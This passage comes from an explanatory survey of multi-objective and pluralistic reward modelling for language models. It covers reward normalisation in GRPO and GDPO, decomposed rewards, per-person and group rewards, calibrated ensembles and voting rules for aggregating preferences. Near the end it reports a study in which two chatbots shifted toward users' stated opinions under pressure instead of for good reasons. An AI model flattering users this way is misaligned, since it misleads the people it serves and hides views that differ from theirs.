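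Chen and colleagues tested RACO on pairs of summaries, with one set of labels for quality and another for brevity. The two labels favored different summaries in 60% of the pairs. When quality had 80% of the weight, RACO and two simpler methods all improved quality in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only RACO also improved brevity. On safety questions, a GPT-5.1 judge told to put harmlessness first preferred RACO's responses to a rival method's 79% of the time in one setting but only 43% in another.

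RACO still depends on linear weighting. Chen and colleagues prove that their method can settle only at points where small changes no longer improve the weighted sum of the losses. The correction may lead training to a better point of this kind, but plain weighting could in principle stop at the same point.

### Detail that disappears inside the training step

A developer can score each objective separately and still lose that detail when the scores are combined. GRPO normally adds up a response's rewards first, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows formally that the resulting signal can't distinguish responses whose weighted totals are equal.

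In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that the division also hides how far apart the totals are. Their method normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. The table shows two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, and leaves out the final rescaling.

| Rewards of the two responses | Totals | Signal if added first (GRPO) | Signal if normalised separately (GDPO) |
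|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

With GRPO, a response that meets both objectives gets no more encouragement than one that meets a single objective. With GDPO, it gets twice as much. Neither method preserves the difference in the last row, because the two normalised rewards cancel. With equal weights, they also cancel when two responses meet only the first objective and a third meets only the second, although Liu and colleagues give this as an example that GDPO can distinguish.

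In a test of how well models call software tools, a small Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. With GDPO, it also used the required format more often (80.7% against 76.3%). The researchers then trained three models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows their accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition exam.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
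|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO did better than GRPO each time, but neither improved on the untrained models. Both did make answers much shorter. Before training, 71% to 92% of answers were over the length limit, and with GDPO at most 6.5% were. On easier tests, the two methods often scored within a point of each other, and GRPO sometimes scored higher.

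Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. Counting the length reward only for correct answers worked better. This way, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME with GDPO, above its score before training, and 53.3% with GRPO. Making the length reward depend on correctness therefore helped about as much as normalising the two rewards separately.

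Normalising separately can also give a minor objective too much influence. That is why the wrong but short answer in Yuan and colleagues' maths example got a stronger signal than the correct but long ones, although their raw scores add up to the same total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a developer's log of training runs, reports a similar problem. None of its four versions of GDPO beat a single reward in which the extra scores counted only if the answer was correct. According to the log, treating every reward equally weakened the signal from correctness. However, one version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this isn't a clean test.

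Overlapping rewards are also a problem. If two of them mostly measure length, adding them counts length twice, even if each has been normalised. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards when setting the size of the signal, but claims only that this can be combined with GDPO, not that it always improves on GDPO. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly. GDPO combines them into one number per response before the model's parameters are updated, so conflicting objectives can still interfere.

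### Extracting objectives from ordinary comparisons

All these methods need someone to name the objectives and score responses on each one. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead try to extract several objectives from comparisons that record only which response the annotator preferred.

A reward model usually represents a response as a list of numbers and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. For every comparison, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's list from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction provides a set of weights, which defines a separate reward. They kept the first 100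 of these "decomposed" rewards and combined them for each new kind of preference, giving more weight to those that best predicted a few sample choices.

With only five sample choices, the combination predicted preferences much better than a single reward did on a test of five qualities, such as humor and scientific rigor.

| Underlying reward model | Single reward | 100 random rewards, best version | 100 decomposed rewards |
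|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The random rewards had arbitrary weights but were adapted to the same sample choices. For Gemma-2B, they account for about 13 of the 19 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having many rewards to choose from and a few examples of the target preference. The extracted directions added a smaller but consistent gain.

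One of the 100 directions picked the more humorous response 96% of the time. That can't be luck, since the best of 100 rewards that guessed at random would typically reach about 64% on a test of that size. But the researchers chose this direction because it scored best on the test examples themselves, which inflates the score. The same direction also did best on user-friendliness, so it may track an informal tone instead of humor. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine each direction by hand to find out what it measures.

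The directions that principal component analysis finds mostly describe how the responses in the dataset differ from one another. If an annotator had chosen the other response, the difference between the two lists would only change sign, which affects the result only through an average subtracted at the start. Apart from that average, the calculation would find the same directions if every choice had been random. People's values enter mainly through the reward model that supplies the lists and the sample choices that set the weights. A direction can therefore be useful for prediction without corresponding to anything a person would recognise as an objective.

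### Who chooses the weights?

Even when objectives are named, their weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the scales of the reward models. If a developer doubled every harmlessness score, the instruction "80% harmless" would produce a more cautious policy than before. A user has to try a few settings to find out what 80% does.

In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) argue against fixing the weights before training, because users' preferences differ and change over time. They propose training a set of policies with different trade-offs, starting each user on a sensible default, and switching policies in response to signals such as facial expressions. They do not test this design experimentally. They acknowledge that the system can correct itself only after it has done something the user disliked, which may be too late to prevent harm.

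Reactions are also a poor guide to objectives that protect other people. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon will be pleased to get them, and would set the weight on harmlessness to zero. A developer could let users adjust tone and detail but keep safety above a minimum. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, trains language models in a similar way, maximising one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

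Changing the weights only adjusts the balance between the objectives that were chosen. If the only rewards are for helpfulness and harmlessness, an annotator who wants an answer about ibuprofen to start with the ulcer warning has no weight to adjust for that preference. Separate rewards also don't resolve disagreement about a single objective. When annotators disagree about what is harmless, the harmlessness reward still combines all their votes into one score.

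### Compared with one well-tuned reward

How much a developer gains from separate rewards depends partly on how the scores are related. If they rise and fall together, combining them into one total loses little, but if they conflict, the balance between them matters a great deal. If they are unrelated, a model may be able to do well on both. Lee and colleagues found nearly unrelated scores in a summarising task, where one reward measured overall quality and the other measured faithfulness to the source. With little trade-off to explore, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups almost vanished, with a hypervolume of 1.478 against 1.470, though Bone Soups did better at its worst weighting.

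MAESTRO also saves little GPU time when a developer already knows the right weights, since its single run took 9.0 GPU hours and each of the 11 separate runs took about 9.3. It saves substantial time only if the developer needs several weightings. MAESTRO did match the separate runs, which suggests that this flexibility needn't make the responses worse.

There is weaker evidence that separate rewards produce a better model for one fixed purpose. Lu and Jiang designed a method that raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on maths problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but answers became less concise. Accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight, so a single reward that favored accuracy from the start might have achieved much of the gain.

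The best evidence for keeping rewards separate comes from GDPO. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO at several weights and report that it balanced accuracy and length better at every one. But accuracy and length are easy to check, and one is much easier to meet than the other. None of these experiments uses people's opinions of the responses to compare a vector method with a carefully tuned single reward given the same resources.

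## Does it help to keep a separate reward for each person or group?

When people disagree about what is harmless, a separate harmlessness score doesn't help, but a separate reward for each person or group of like-minded people might. Fitting these rewards usually requires knowing which votes came from the same person, and anonymous votes don't include that information.

### What a second answer reveals

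Suppose 100 annotators split 50–50 between the reassuring response A and the cautious response B to the ibuprofen prompt. As with the earlier 60–40 vote, the totals don't show whether everyone picked at random or the annotators form two groups with firm, opposing preferences. To find out, the developer asks each annotator to choose between a reassuring and a cautious answer about another painkiller.

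| One person's two choices | If nobody cares | If there are two firm camps |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring both times | 25 people | 50 people |
| Cautious both times | 25 people | 50 people |
| One of each | 50 people | 0 people |

The second vote is also 50–50 in both cases. Only the link between each person's two answers distinguishes indifference from conflict.

The distinction affects what the developer should do next. Saravanan and colleagues consider three options: treating the disagreement as noise, personalising the answers, or asking people for more information. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous votes chose among these hardly better than chance. The developer needed repeated answers to tell when to personalise, and had to let people abstain to tell when to ask for more information.

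Under ideal conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to learn the full distribution of preferences in a population. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each person has a weight for every feature of a response and prefers the response with the higher weighted sum. They also assume that the developer can question as many people as necessary and can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. They prove that one comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest average benefit, but not to measure how unequally people benefit. With two comparisons per person, the developer can learn how common every combination of weights is. One comparison can also be enough for this if people say whether their preference is strong.

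The result for one comparison seems to contradict *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, in which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so a person who cares little about caution must care more about something else, and other questions will reveal it. Shirali and colleagues allow one type of user to care ten times as much as another about everything. Real populations probably include such differences. A developer also can't always produce two responses that differ in exactly the right way.

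An extra assumption can sometimes make up for not knowing which answers came from the same person. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two annotators' separate preferences from comparisons that don't record who made them, but only by starting with the correct model of how those annotators choose, which developers rarely have.

Most of these results depend on the assumption that a person's preferences are stable apart from random error. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, most annotators were more consistent than chance, but their consistency varied smoothly, with no clear divide between reliable and unreliable people. A developer therefore can't make the assumption true by removing a few careless annotators.

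### Groups and shared components

The simplest design puts annotators into groups and fits a reward to each group. The groups can come from demographic data or from the annotators' choices. To form groups from choices, an algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward best predicts their choices, refits every group's reward, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest clustering when individuals have given too little data for rewards of their own. Using more groups lets each reward fit its members more closely, but leaves fewer comparisons to learn it from.

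People needn't belong to a single group, though. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, explains a method called LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling. It learns a few reward functions that everyone shares, v₁ to v_K, and gives each person n a weight for each of them:

rₙ(x, y) = wₙ₁ · v₁(x, y) + … + wₙ_K · v_K(x, y)

1. The developer collects comparisons labelled with a code for each annotator.
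2. Training adjusts the shared functions and everyone's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.
3. When a new person arrives, the shared functions stay fixed, and the developer fits only that person's K weights.

For example, one shared function might score caution and another directness. If answer A scores 1 for caution and 3 for directness, and answer B scores 3 and 1, someone who weights caution at 0.8 and directness at 0.2 gives A 1.4 and B 2.6. Someone with the opposite weights gives A 2.6 and B 1.4. The learned functions often won't have such clear meanings. Freedman cites a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to fit a person's weights.

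*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of several prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point, and a response scores higher the closer it is to the user's blend of those points. This suits preferences for a middle amount of something, such as answers of about 100 words. In the other version, what the user wants can also depend on the prompt.

They tested the second version on summaries of Reddit posts. The baselines used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's choice.

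| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, one profile per person | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, small | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL adapted to each new person using ten of their choices, while the personalised baselines did no better on new people than plain DPO. But this test used artificial preferences. A majority group always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so knowing a person's group was enough to predict all their choices. On Pick-a-Pic, which records real people's choices between generated images, PAL was only 2.5% more accurate than the best existing model. PRISM-X also found only a marginal gain from personal tuning. Personal rewards work when people differ simply and consistently, but the benefit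 for real users looks much smaller so far.

### Matching the split without names

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a design that doesn't need to know who said what. They train an ensemble of rewards, each with a weight, and call it pairwise calibrated if its members' votes match the annotators' votes. On a 60–40 pair, the members that prefer A should hold 60% of the weight. The error is

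average of (p̂ − p)²

where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response and p̂ is the weight of the members that do.

Training adds one member at a time:

1. Fit a reward to the vote shares, without first reducing them to majority labels.
2. On every pair, subtract the ensemble's share from the annotators' share. If the first reward prefers A on the 60–40 pair, the difference is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.
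3. Fit the next reward to these differences, so that it concentrates on the pairs with the largest errors.
4. Recalculate all the weights, and return to step 2.

If the second reward scores B higher and gets a weight of 0.4, the error on this pair disappears. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but a small ensemble can come close, just as a small random poll can approximate the opinion of a whole population. If the members were 25 annotators chosen at random, the average squared error would be at most 0.01.

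The researchers trained up to eight rewards on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four rewards matched the vote shares better than any single reward that always picks a winner could, and the gains tapered off at about six.

That baseline is easy to beat. It always picks A, which gives an error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error. The ensemble's real advantage is that each member can be used to train a policy with its own consistent outlook. The researchers didn't train those policies, but they found that the members ranked the same 100 responses differently.

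The members of an ensemble may not resemble any real person, however. Suppose half the annotators want cautious, short answers and the other half want direct, long ones. Votes on caution and on length would each split 50–50. An ensemble would match both votes if one member rewarded cautious, long answers and the other rewarded direct, short ones, even though no annotator wants either combination. Recording which votes came from the same person would reveal the mistake.

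The system can show a user answers from several of the resulting policies, merge those answers into one, use the policy that best fits what the user has asked for, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. With random selection, the answers reflect the population over many conversations, but an individual user may get an answer meant for somebody else.

### When everyone gets the same policy

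Separate rewards don't always lead to separate behaviour. A chatbot may have no information about a new user, or a developer may want one standard of truth or safety for everybody. In either case, the developer must decide how to combine the rewards.

One answer is to protect whichever group does worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns a reward for each group and then trains one policy to raise the lowest group average:

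maximise the minimum over groups g of the average of r_g(x, y), minus the usual KL penalty

The college chatbot shows a difficulty with the worst-off rule. An answer with the Pell Grant information was worth 1 to each poorer student and 0 to each richer one. An answer without it was worth 0 to each poorer student and 0.1 to each richer one. If we ignore the KL penalty, the best policy under the rule depends on how the developer measures each group's benefit.

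| Measure of benefit | Share of answers that include the information |
|---|---|
| The values above | 9% |
| The same, with 1 added to all benefits of richer students | 100% |
| Each group's share of its best possible result | 50% |

With the original values, the richer students are the worst-off group whenever the chatbot includes the information more than 9% of the time. Adding 1 to all of the richer students' benefits makes the poorer students worst off instead, even though no student would choose differently. Comparisons depend only on the gaps between rewards, so we can't tell from them which of the first two rows is right.

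The average doesn't have this problem, because adding 1 to every richer student's benefits raises the average for both answers by 0.8. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards, possibly plus a constant, always leads to the same policy whichever equally plausible rewards the developer uses. They favor the plain average, which counts everyone equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. The proof shows that a developer who wants to protect the worst-off group needs a way to compare benefits between groups, and comparisons within each group don't provide one. It doesn't show that protecting that group is wrong.

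Training a model with the worst-off rule also takes a lot of computation. Shapira, Xiong and Singh write in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that rules other than weighted sums normally require retraining whenever the developer adjusts them. Their method reduces the computation by breaking such a rule into a series of weighted sums.

### Learning the average reward

The average is harder to learn than it looks. Consider three equally common types of user who compare A with B.

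| Type | Reward of B minus reward of A | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1.5 | 18% |
| Second | −1.5 | 18% |
| Third | 4 | 98% |
| Average | 0.33 | 45% |

B has the higher average reward, but A wins the pooled vote, so a method that trains on pooled votes will favor A however many votes it gets. The right answer here is the policy that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. Statisticians call a method consistent if its answer approaches the right one as the data grow without limit, so this method is inconsistent.

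Shirali and colleagues found a consistent way to train the policy directly. It needs one vote from each type on every pair, and uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. In the example, all three choose B 3.3% of the time and all three choose A 1.2% of the time. The chance of a unanimous vote is the product of the individual chances, so the ratio of these shares is the product of the three types' odds of choosing B. The logarithm of that ratio is the sum of their reward gaps, which is 1, and dividing it by three gives the correct average of 0.33.

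But this method discards more than 95% of the pairs in the example. The researchers prove that with more than three types of user who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, any consistent loss for training the policy directly must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A direct method therefore can't be both consistent and efficient with data in this setting.

They offer two ways around this. The first needs only two answers from the same person, which the developer uses to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary and to correct the training loss. This improves on DPO but isn't consistent. The second fits a separate reward for each type, averages the rewards, relabels the comparisons with the average and trains the policy on the new labels. If the developer can learn each type's reward, this method is consistent and uses all the data, but it requires more training and storage.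 Separate rewards can therefore help even when every user gets the same policy.

In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with the choices of three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Ordinary DPO ranked responses in the same order as the average reward in 67.4% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the consistent method. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. But the simulation redrew the three votes on each pair until they agreed, so the method didn't lose any pairs. A developer with real annotators would have to pay for the votes that the method discards.

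### A jury with an explicit voting rule

Freedman combines the personal rewards only when the system has to answer. A language model writes several candidate responses, each personal reward is used to rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anyone can then check each ranking and see which response another rule would have picked.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She gave each person weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and respect for authority, based on her own assumptions about each period. The fitted rewards ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the simulated people's true rewards. She then compared four voting rules on three questions. When all the jurors came from the same century, the rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed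 on only one of the three questions.

On a question about gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose the same response as the 16th-century jury under two voting rules that depend on first choices. Under Borda and Copeland, it usually chose the 20th-century jury's response. The test is too small and artificial to show how often the choice of rule would change the result with real users, but it shows why that choice matters most when disagreement is greatest.

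A jury also restores the incentive to misreport preferences. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators an amount that depends on what they report, set so that honesty is their best strategy. This would be easier to arrange with paid annotators than with users who press a thumbs-up button.

### Objections to personal rewards

**Little data per person.** Ten comparisons can be enough to identify a new user's type, even if her answers are inconsistent. The 68% repeat rate in the earlier ten-person test is what we would expect if each answer matched the person's usual preference 80% of the time. Suppose a new user is this consistent and belongs to one of two types. If the types disagree about all ten pairs, choosing the type that fits most of her answers would be wrong only about 2% of the time. If they disagree about only two of the pairs, it would be wrong 20% of the time. The choice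 of questions may therefore matter more than their number.

Grouping people by age, religion or country needs less data from each person, but it risks stereotyping them. Halpern and colleagues, in their study of ensembles, cite evidence that demographic and ideological traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They also cite evidence that language models often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers when told to adopt a group's viewpoint. Fitting weights to a person's own choices avoids guessing from demographics, but it can still misjudge people whose tastes don't match the shared components.

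A reward that predicts what a user likes may teach the system to flatter her by agreeing with her. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a chatbot that echoes every user would look diverse overall, though no user would meet a view different from her own. They tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on questions about contested values. Both tended to move towards the user's opinion, and both scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons instead of under pressure. Neither model had a personal reward for each user, so the test doesn't show whether such rewards make flattery worse. The researchers also cite tests of personalised assistants in which flattery was among the main failures of ten leading models.

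The related worry about echo chambers is based more on argument than on measurement. In their social-choice survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A small ensemble limits this somewhat, because users share a few broad outlooks instead of each getting their own. Showing several answers side by side would limit it further, but would also give people more to read.

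Keeping separate weights for each person also creates a privacy risk, because the weights are a profile that might reveal someone's religion or politics even if the file contains no name. Some of the benefits require much less than a full profile. The correction to DPO uses only pairs of answers from the same person, so the developer could give each pair its own random code and not keep a longer history. A pairwise-calibrated ensemble doesn't need even those pairs. Tests of predictive accuracy don't measure how much a set of weights reveals about a person, so that would have to be tested separately.

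**Preferences that a system shouldn't serve.** An ensemble that matches the annotators faithfully will also match any who want abuse or dangerous instructions. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the members that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. They add that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split on highly contested or sensitive questions. But their method identifies outliers only by how often they disagree with other people, not why, so a developer could remove a member that rewards helping users hurt someone, and also one that represents the only pharmacist among the annotators.
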